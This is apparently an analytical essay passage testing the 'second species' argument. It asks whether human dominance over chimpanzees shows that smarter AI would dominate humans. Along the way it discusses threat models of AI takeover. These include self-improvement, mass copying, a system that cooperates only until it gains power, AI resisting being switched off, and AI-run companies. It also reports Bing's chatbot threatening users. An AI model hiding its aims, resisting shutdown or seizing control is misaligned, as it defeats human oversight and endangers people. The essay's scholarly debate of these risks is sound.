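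Reasoning may also have to reach a certain level before culture is worth having. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* concludes that learning from others takes hold only in an intermediate range of individual ability, because individuals below that range know too little to be worth copying and those above it hardly need to copy. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* also argues that individual intelligence is key, because people have to invent practices and choose among them. It adds that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce things that no genius could invent alone.

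However, social life may have come first. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) proposes that foragers moved between camps and cooperated with unrelated people, creating networks in which better teaching and copying were an advantage. Boyd and colleagues suggest that useful culture then favoured larger brains to store it, which might explain why human brains grew rapidly over the past half a million years. If so, cognition grew partly because of social life, and even the calculation with ratios cannot separate their contributions.

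### The Stone Age genius

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that individual intelligence is not the source of human power. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans and has furniture, electronics and any amount of information.

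Grace attributes the gap to Bob's inheriting the discoveries and artefacts of everyone between Alice and himself, and to his living among people who coordinate far better. Alice might occasionally attend a large meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks and instant messages. Grace says that geniuses today live much like people of average intelligence, in answer to the objection that intelligence might still give a huge advantage among people who share the same knowledge. She thinks connection with a large community of past and present minds probably matters much more to human success than individual intelligence does.

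Alice is cleverer than Bob, yet she is poor and has far less power. This is a good objection to the sufficiency reading, but it does not show that cognition matters less. Grace herself writes that much of Bob's power probably came from the intelligence of Alice and the people who came after her. On this account, people pooled their reasoning and stored it in tools and techniques, so human power is still largely cognitive even though Bob did almost none of the thinking.

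But not everything in the store began as somebody's reasoning. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, but they were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where, as Boyd and colleagues report, the plates turned out to work. Reimer had reasoned about the problem, and the younger men noticed the result, but nobody had put the plates underwater to make them work better. Reasoning can even lead people to abandon a practice that protects them. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide and needs long soaking. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time, so a cook who reasonably stopped soaking the root once it tasted fine would poison her family.

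Grace's comparison also leaves cognition nearly constant. Alice and Bob both have human brains, so only their circumstances can explain a large difference between them. Her point about modern geniuses has the same limitation. Lewontin's alternative to dividing up causes is a "norm of reaction", a table of the outcomes that follow from each combination of them. A rough one for this case needs a second row:

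| | Little accumulated culture | Modern accumulated culture |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Alice: simple tools, hunting in groups | Bob: a share in farming, medicine and industry |
| Chimpanzee brain | Wild chimpanzee: simple tools, some hunting | Chimpanzee in a human home: some new habits, no part in running anything |

Adding culture, which is the move from left to right in the table, makes an enormous difference to the human and very little to the chimpanzee. Someone who looks only at the top row will conclude that human power comes from culture, while someone who looks only at the right-hand column will conclude that it comes from the brain. Brain and culture are like Lewontin's bricklayer and mortar mixer, who build a wall together in a way that leaves no means of dividing the credit between them.

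Grace measures power by what a person can obtain, which is not the same as dominance over other species. Bob eats chicken, but he has almost no control over what happens to chickens, and he couldn't eradicate a disease. Alice's people may have helped wipe out mammoths. Grace's comparison is therefore mainly evidence about living standards, with some bearing on control and little on dominance by effect.

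### Hands, fire, crops and coal

Some conditions of human dominance are only partly cognitive, or not cognitive at all. One way to weigh each condition is to ask what would probably have happened without it.

Without hands, people could not have made a spear or a needle, however well they understood how it worked. Pinker notes that grasping hands and upright walking came before the growth of the brain and the use of tools. He suggests that they made intelligence more useful, because an animal that could imagine a tool could also make and carry it. So without hands, the human brain might never have evolved. But chimpanzees also have hands, though with a weaker precision grip, so hands explain little of the difference between the two species.

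Dolphins are the usual example of intelligence without hands. A bottlenose dolphin's brain is about 1,600 cubic centimetres, larger than a human's, and relative to body size it is much larger than a chimpanzee's. Dolphins live long, social lives and learn from one another. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some learn from their mothers to wear sponges on their beaks while searching the sea floor for fish. But dolphins can't shape stone with flippers or light fires under water, so even with human minds they would have no way to cook, fire clay or smelt metal. They might herd fish, but it is hard to see how they could control many species for many purposes.

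This is a strong reason to reject the sufficiency reading, but it relies on imagined dolphins. Real dolphins have no known language like ours and no known technology that improves over generations, so we can't tell whether they are held back by lacking those abilities or by lacking hands. Octopuses, by contrast, are clever and can grasp things with their eight arms, but most live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have no time to pass anything on.

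Fire is partly a product of cognition, and Boyd and colleagues list it with cooking and weapons among the products of culture that then changed human bodies. But fire also needs dry fuel and air with at least about 16 per cent oxygen, which people did nothing to provide. Without fire, humans would probably have stayed in warm places and would have had no metals. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooked food also helped supply the energy for large brains, though researchers dispute when regular cooking began. Human cognition might therefore have been weaker without fire too.

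Species fit for domestication mattered most to human numbers and to the range of human control. The geographer Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that people had domesticated only 14 of 148 candidate species of large plant-eating mammals because the rest had drawbacks such as slow growth or a bad temper. If every animal had been as unmanageable as the zebra, and no grass had been worth sowing, the world might hold only a few million foragers. Australia before European settlement is close to a test of this. Its people had no livestock and few if any domesticated crops, and they lived at low densities, but they changed much of the continent with fire.

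Fossil fuels came too late to explain how humans first gained power over large animals. The English had exterminated their wolves by about 1500, using dogs, traps and bounties. The size of the human population depends much more on these fuels. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when most of the world still relied on wood, wind and muscle. By common estimates, nitrogen fertiliser, made mainly from natural gas and coal, now feeds nearly half of humanity. Without fossil fuels, people would also have had far less effect on the climate.

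These thought experiments measure how necessary each condition was, so the shares they assign can add up to more than 100 per cent. Without farming, the human population might be a thousandth of its present size, so we could attribute 99.9 per cent of the population to farming. But farming required human cognition, so we could attribute just as much to cognition.

### What each sense of dominance allows

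For all three senses, the evidence rules out the sufficiency reading, and the largest-share reading can't be assessed until someone chooses a measure. How well the evidence supports the other two readings depends on the sense.

Krill have about as much total mass as people, so a species does not need cognition to dominate by mass. Humans did need it to reach eight billion, because they did so through farming, fertiliser and medicine. But people had the same brains twelve thousand years ago, when there may have been only about four of them for each chimpanzee. Cognition therefore explains today's difference in numbers between humans and chimpanzees only if it includes accumulated culture.

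A species can have enormous effects without cognition, as cyanobacteria did. Human effects did depend on cognition, and individual cognition probably explains more of the difference between humans and chimpanzees in their effects than in their biomass. Hunters with stone-tipped weapons needed far less accumulated knowledge than farmers or engineers do, but they still helped to remove most of the largest animals from several continents. However, these hunters had inherited their weapon designs from earlier generations, and they did the most damage where the animals had never met people.

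The necessity and difference readings are both strongest when dominance means control. The necessity reading is partly true by definition, because a species can't pursue many changing aims without some way to learn. The difference reading is an empirical finding, and the best evidence for it is that chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to farm, breed animals or make vaccines. They seem to lack both the ability to reason well about causes and the ability to learn faithfully from others, and nobody has yet separated the effects of the two.

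## Whether the chimpanzee-to-human argument changes the meaning of dominance

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses and seems valid only because of the change. In a textbook example, a ham sandwich is better than nothing, and nothing is better than lasting happiness, so a ham sandwich is better than lasting happiness. The argument from chimpanzees to AI has the same fault if humans dominate chimpanzees in one sense and the conclusion needs another. It has five steps:

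1. Humans dominate other species and chimpanzees do not.
2. A small difference in cognition explains this.
3. So small gains in cognition yield vast power.
4. AI will exceed humans in cognition.
5. So AI will dominate humans, perhaps quickly.

Many people who reject the argument accept the forecast that AI will exceed humans in cognition. They mostly dispute the explanation of human dominance and the two inferences that begin with "so".

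### How its supporters put it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of the argument in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He writes that predators and prey evolved weapons and defences against each other for ages without any species winning. Then an animal appeared without armour, claws or venom, and its descendants built nuclear weapons and left footprints on the Moon. An observer at the start would have ruled this out, because the animal's fingers could not cut stone and its body could not get hot enough to melt metal. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they say that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet without a robot body.

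AI Impacts has collected several later versions of the argument. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had not switched humanity off, and answered that people can anticipate threats and plan around them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the "gorilla problem" of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in 2020 that AI systems will eventually surpass people at the kinds of tasks people use to keep control, and that humanity might then become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) calls this the "second species" argument. He says it is very far from airtight, but likes it as an intuition pump, a story that makes a conclusion easier to imagine without proving it.

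All of these writers worry about control, so none of their arguments requires humans to be dominant by mass. But they differ in how much they rely on the chimpanzee comparison. Ngo hardly relies on it, because he starts from the tasks that keep people in control and asks who will be better at them. Carlsmith's first premise already describes AI as more powerful than humans, which skips the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom's Neanderthal example fits the argument badly, because Neanderthals had brains as large as those of living people.

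In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. If intelligence means successful steering, then more intelligence brings more control almost by definition. The uncertain part of the argument is then whether a machine that outperforms people on cognitive tasks is also better at steering the world.

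### One meaning at a time

Each column of the table uses one sense of dominance. The table omits the forecast about AI's cognition, which is the same in all three.

| Step | By mass | By effect | By control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans dominate and chimpanzees do not | True of the two species, false of humans among all life | True | Mostly true, though not of rats or mosquitoes |
| A small cognitive difference explains this | Only with accumulated culture | Partly | Largely, if cognition includes learning from others, but "small" is doubtful |
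| Small cognitive gains yield vast power | Does not follow | Does not follow | Possible, but one case cannot establish it |
| AI will dominate humans | AI will exist in many copies or in heavy machines | AI will change the planet a great deal | AI will decide what happens to people |

If dominance means biomass, the argument's conclusion is harmless. AI systems have no biomass, so the nearest equivalents are the number of copies and the weight of the machines that run them. There are already more mobile phone subscriptions than people, but this doesn't give phones power over anyone.

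If dominance means effect, the conclusion could still be terrible. Moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, died out because people ate them and cleared their forests, even though nobody wanted them extinct. AI could likewise ruin people's lives as a side effect. But cyanobacteria changed the air without any cognition, so a forecast about effects should depend less on how clever AI systems are than on how much land, energy and machinery they use. For example, a simple program running thousands of factories could do more damage than a far more intelligent program without access to any resources.

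The conclusion has its usual meaning only if "dominance" means control. In that sense, the premise about humans is mostly true, and cognition is a plausible explanation of it. The argument still needs support for its claim about small gains. It also needs two premises that the five steps leave out, that AI systems will have aims that conflict with people's and that they will have some means of acting on those aims.

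### What ants and bacteria refute

The argument about AI claims that enough intelligence brings dominance, so a counterexample would have to be an intelligent animal that does not dominate. People sometimes cite ants and bacteria against the argument because they do very well without much intelligence. These examples show only that dominance does not require intelligence, at least if dominance means mass or effect.

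Grace's example that elephants do not rule gnats is the right kind of counterexample, but supporters of the argument can reply that elephants fall below the threshold at which intelligence starts to matter.

Ants and bacteria limit the evidence that can support the argument. If large numbers and planetary effects can arise without intelligence, the eight billion people alive today and the carbon dioxide they have added to the air are poor evidence of what intelligence does. Someone who cites population and emissions to show how powerful a clever species becomes, and then concludes that a cleverer machine would control people, has changed the meaning of dominance from numbers and planetary effects to control.

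### From effects to control

AI Impacts' summary of the argument comes close to making this change. It refers to human dominance "in controlling the world (including sending [other animals] extinct)". People exercised control when they eradicated smallpox, because they set out to do it. But nobody planned the extinction of the mammoths, and most extinctions people have caused were side effects of hunting, farming or shipping.

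The argument survives if we discard the unintended extinctions, because people still decide what happens to bison, chickens and smallpox.

Rats, mosquitoes and bacteria escape human control mainly by breeding fast, so these exceptions are less reassuring than they seem. Humans have few children, take many years to raise them and depend on visible farms, power stations and water supplies, which makes them more like bison than rats as targets. Unlike bison, though, humans can notice a threat, work out where it comes from and organise against it.

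Grace also objects that "control" is vague, and that the argument seems to assume it is zero-sum when it is not. A new vaccine, for example, gives people more control over a disease without taking any from anyone else. AI could add to human control in the same way as long as its aims match people's. AI and people compete for control only where their aims conflict, so an increase in AI's abilities is not in itself a loss for people.

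### From one brain to a civilisation

The second shift is more serious. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay locates the power to reach the Moon, cure smallpox and manufacture computers "only a few centimeters behind their own eyes". No single person's brain has that power. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and they relied on centuries of earlier work in mathematics, metallurgy and chemistry. Yudkowsky also mocks people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, because guns are themselves a product of human brains. He is right about their origin, but developing them took a great many people several hundred years.

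Brains give rise to culture, but crediting them with everything culture achieves is misleading when the argument turns to AI. If human power comes from billions of people pooling what they know, a machine cleverer than one person does not necessarily have the source of that power. Grace puts the error at a factor of about a hundred thousand, using the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The project took some hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people of his time. She adds that a person twice as clever as everyone else only gets a bigger share of the technology everyone else can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good.

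Predicting that AI will exceed one person's abilities is therefore different from predicting that it will exceed humanity's pooled abilities. The argument is equivocal if its support is for the first prediction but its conclusion depends on the second.

Grace's view of AI makes the gap between them smaller. Her best guess in 2022 was that AI systems will easily outdo people both at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which might leave them better placed than the usual argument suggests. The part about knowledge has decent support. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that language models train on far more text than a person could read. Another replies that the same program and computing power in 1950 might have produced very little, because there was no internet to learn from. That is a reason to credit human culture with much of what the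 models can do, but it does not make them less capable, just as people can use antibiotics they did not discover.

Some knowledge is harder to get from text. People learn by copying habits and working alongside others, and a factory contains solutions that even its owner may be unable to explain. Grace expects AI systems to be able to learn in these ways too, if people give them the same opportunities.

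AI systems' main advantage in coordination is that they can be copied. According to the same discussion, training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, while a program could copy itself in seconds or minutes. A thousand copies would have the same skills and could share what they learned more exactly than people can in speech. They would not necessarily cooperate, since copies working for rival companies would have different instructions. The systems' total capability also matters. Grace thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

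### From being able to wanting to

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to a different shift, the equating of intelligence with dominance, which he considered the central mistake in the debate about existential risk. He wrote that the cleverest people do not usually run things, and that the desire to dominate comes from having evolved in a social hierarchy. By his account, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have this desire, but orangutans, which are clever and solitary, do not. He expects engineers to design AI that is like a brilliant political staffer who does not want the politician's job.

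LeCun uses "dominate" to mean rank within a group, which has little to do with human control over other species. A farmer who keeps hens wants eggs and feels no urge to outrank the birds, but still decides how they live. An AI with a goal could similarly come into conflict with people over money, electricity or whether to switch it off, even if it had no desire for power. The side better at predicting the results of its actions would then have an advantage, though money, allies and trust would also matter.

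LeCun's example of the staff member is less reassuring than he intends. Some dictators began as trusted subordinates. A system that understood its position might also cooperate only while cooperation brought it more responsibility, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do later. And developers who want a submissive assistant may not know how to build one. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users soon after launch, though nobody had designed it to do so.

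Still, LeCun has found a gap in the argument. Dominance by control is a capacity, and the argument supports at most the claim that AI will have it. Showing that AI would use it against people takes a further argument. Grace doubts that most goals would give AI a reason to. She would like some good romance in her life, for example, and ruling the universe might help a little, but it would take such an absurd amount of effort that the idea never comes up. Takeover might be much easier for an AI than for her. How much easier it would have to be before it became the best way to pursue an ordinary goal is an empirical question that the comparison with chimpanzees does not answer.

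Grace also points out that a system can reliably bring about a result without searching for new ways to do it. She imagines a machine that tidies a house through a huge number of fixed reactions. It would have something like an aim, but it would not work out another way to achieve it in an unfamiliar situation, so it would do poorly on the range test for control. The danger comes from systems that look for new methods when the old ones fail, and the same ability makes them useful to their owners.

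### How small is "small", and how vast is "vast"?

The claim that small gains in cognition yield vast power is about how much power each unit of cognition adds. That amount depends on the unit, and proponents rarely specify one.

If brain volume is used as a rough measure of cognition, the difference between chimpanzees and humans is large or small depending on which scale one prefers. In cubic centimetres, the step from chimpanzee to human is 70 per cent of the distance from mouse to human. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, it is only about 15 per cent, because going from a chimpanzee's brain volume to a human's takes less than two doublings and going from a mouse's takes more than eleven.

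Control has no agreed unit, so population can serve as the measure of power. If the number of humans per chimpanzee equals the ratio of their brain sizes, about 3.4, raised to some exponent, then today's 36,000 humans per chimpanzee give an exponent of 8.6. Twelve thousand years ago, when there may have been four humans per chimpanzee, the exponent was 1.1. Another doubling of brain size would therefore be predicted to increase the human population nearly 400-fold using today's exponent, but only a little over twofold using the older one. Brains were the same size at both dates. The apparent returns to brain size rose because people had accumulated more culture.

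Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also puts little weight on brain size, because he thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work. He concludes from the fossils only that gains in cognition do not always require exponential increases in hardware, since human ancestors became much more capable without brains a hundred times larger.

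He also argues that extra thinking must have remained useful as human ancestors became cleverer. Suppose a mutation allowed the human brain to do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would have kept the energy saving and left people with smaller brains. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that extra thinking must have been worth the additional energy. But the benefit in this argument is a larger number of surviving offspring, which people could have gained by outwitting their neighbours. In that case, brain growth would not be evidence that thinking gave humans power over other species.

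Among modern humans, differences in cognitive ability seem to have a small effect on income but a large effect on scientific output. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and remarks that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person of his day, with a brain less than twice the size.

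Chess ratings show how a small gap in ability can produce a large difference in results. Vinding gives a rating of about 300 for an early beginner and 2,882 for the best human on record, and cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3,600. On that scale the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Vinding concludes that the range of human ability is wide, and that the room above it may be narrower than people assume. But under the rating formula, a player who is D points behind can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available points. With a gap of 718 points, the best human would score about 1.6 per cent against perfect play, losing nearly every game.

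Control depends on who wins when aims conflict. A modest lead in planning ability can decide that if the contest is enough like chess, but many contests are not. Better planning helps little where luck decides the outcome, or where the other side started with far more money and land.

### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that we can learn much about AI from how fast ability increased between chimpanzees and humans. According to the wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*, he argued in a 2018 blog post that the evolution of chimpanzees did not favour animals that were good at technology, science or passing on culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but they did not evolve because they would have brought an individual chimpanzee little benefit. Once evolution began to favour such abilities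 in human ancestors, progress was fast.

An inactive person who takes up running also improves quickly at first, but that doesn't show how much a trained athlete would gain from the same exercise. Christiano thinks AI is more like the athlete because developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. They are therefore unlikely to leave a simple and powerful improvement untried for long, and usefulness should grow fairly smoothly.

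*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post about AI takeoff (the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it), finds this plausible but far from fully convincing. It suggests that culture may suddenly become worthwhile once copying is accurate enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill lasts for ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it lasts for twenty, and at 99 per cent for a hundred. A gradual improvement in memory or attention could therefore produce an abrupt change in how much a population knows, even if evolution had favoured culture all along. The post's very rough estimates are a 45 per cent chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because evolution did not directly select for it, and a 40 per cent chance that they lack it mainly because it would not have been much use to them.

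Developers can also overlook important improvements. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks after a critical book was published in 1969, but today's systems depend on them. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts a neural network, rather than designing its details themselves. If they reward what is easy to measure, they may neglect an important ability, much as evolution did. The post gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement.

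Another difficulty is that nobody knows which trait caused humans' rise. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that a trait caused it just because modern humans are exceptional in that trait. Genes and culture have shaped each other for some ten thousand generations, so children's talent for learning from adults, for example, may be as much a result of culture as a cause of it.

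If Christiano is right, the argument no longer supports a sudden jump, but its conclusion still holds because people could also lose control gradually. He expects AI to advance without a jump, but much faster than in mainstream forecasts.

### Where "quickly" comes from

Humans gained wide control over other species long after their brains had stopped growing, so the human case gives little support to the claim that dominance would come "quickly", if that means fast enough to worry governments. Yudkowsky bases his claim about speed on a separate premise, that AI can improve itself. People who invented farming or science could not use what they gained to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could use its gains to improve its algorithms and add hardware.

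He illustrates the idea with the first human-made nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942, though he says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. Each neutron that split an atom led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. It doubled only every two minutes, because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. With the same multiplier and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

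Self-improvement could work similarly. Whether it continues depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and its speed depends on how long each round takes. Rewriting an algorithm might take minutes, while building a chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky expects an AI to favour the quick methods, but accepts that slow experiments and machinery could hold it back. Grace notes that technology already helps people improve technology without causing an explosion. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore needs evidence that the self-improvement loop is fast, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't provide it.

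### Steps that can be taken only once

Vinding argues that the decisive differences between humans and chimpanzees are steps from nothing to something. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have symbolic language and improve on the technology of earlier generations. An AI might describe planets' orbits more accurately or harvest more energy than people do, but it cannot repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

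Yudkowsky considers the same objection at length and tests it with a thought experiment. In a simple version, a population's power depends on how much of their thinking its members can add together, and one person's isolated thinking counts as 1.

| Population | Share of thinking added together | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | None | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | 10 |
| 1,000 | All | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 per cent | 1 million |

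A thousand individuals who can share 1 per cent of their thinking beat a hundred million who share none, but even a thousand who share everything lose to a hundred million who share 1 per cent. The first small amount of sharing would then have been the important step, as Vinding says, and perfecting it would not bring another such victory. But this result depends on perfect sharers being few. If AI systems can copy themselves, there could be many more than a thousand, and a hundred million of them would have a hundred times as much power as the same number of people sharing 1 per cent.

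Yudkowsky's main reply is that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have passed every important threshold already. He finds it easier to believe that humans are 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent past the threshold for sharing knowledge than that they are 99 per cent past it. He also asks why the printing press was followed by gains that seem larger than those from speech or writing, if those two were the one great step.

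Colonial history also counts against Vinding's argument, because a difference of degree was enough for Europeans to gain control over much of the world. They and the people they colonised all had language and accumulated technology, but the colonisers had the help of ships, guns, local allies and, in the Americas, diseases such as smallpox. Vinding's argument is more convincing against the idea that AI would be as incomprehensible to people as politics is to chimpanzees. People conquered by an empire could often understand well what was happening to them.

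### The argument with one meaning throughout

Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) credits human power to intelligence, learning and coordination together, which avoids the confusion between one brain and many. With that change, and with dominance meaning control at every step, the argument becomes:

1. People control what happens to most large animals because, by reasoning, learning from one another and coordinating, they find ways to get what they want faster than the animals can respond.
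2. AI systems, taken together, may become better at all of this than people are, taken together.
3. Some of these systems may have aims that conflict with people's and keep pursuing them when people resist.
4. They may have the means to act, through machines, money or people willing to work for them.
5. If so, they could probably make people's fates follow those aims.

This version does not equivocate, but it claims less than the original. It drops "small", because it now compares the abilities of two populations, and it also drops "quickly". It no longer extrapolates from humans and chimpanzees to predict what AI will do. It uses them only to show that a population can gain wide control over others without being stronger or having better natural weapons. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

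But the argument then depends mostly on premises about AI that the chimpanzee comparison cannot support. Nobody knows how large a lead in these abilities would be decisive against opponents who can also reason and organise, or whether there is another threshold above the human level. Grace adds that AI systems may lack legal rights, property and people's trust, and that the proceeds of their work may go to their owners. A very capable system with none of these advantages could gain power slowly or not at all.

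### Technology, institutions and companies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming rivals to humanity. Their view implies that human power lies more in technology than in brains, and if so, AI adds to the power of the people who use it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, traces the disagreement to how capability relates to power. People who fear superintelligence expect a more capable system to be more powerful almost automatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor think its power depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

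Grace also argues that AI systems may never gain an overwhelming lead if people always have tools as good as the systems they face. A system that makes art on its own initiative would have worked far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps not much faster than an artist in late 2022 using an AI image generator. She expects independent systems to have an advantage mainly in fast-changing situations, where people have no time to consult a tool.

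History supports the claim that human power lies largely in technology, since people with the same brains went from spears to satellites. But that power will not necessarily stay with people. Electricity cannot invent a better generator or decide whom to supply. If AI systems come to do most of the inventing and deciding, they would control the technology that gives people their power. The disagreement is therefore about how much of that work people will hand over, and whether they could take it back.

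Grace points out that the argument for AI risk seems to apply to companies as well. Companies pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and they can do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous has to explain how it differs from companies. One possible difference is that companies consist of people. A company whose managers, engineers and guards were all AI systems would have no employees who could refuse an order or go to the police.
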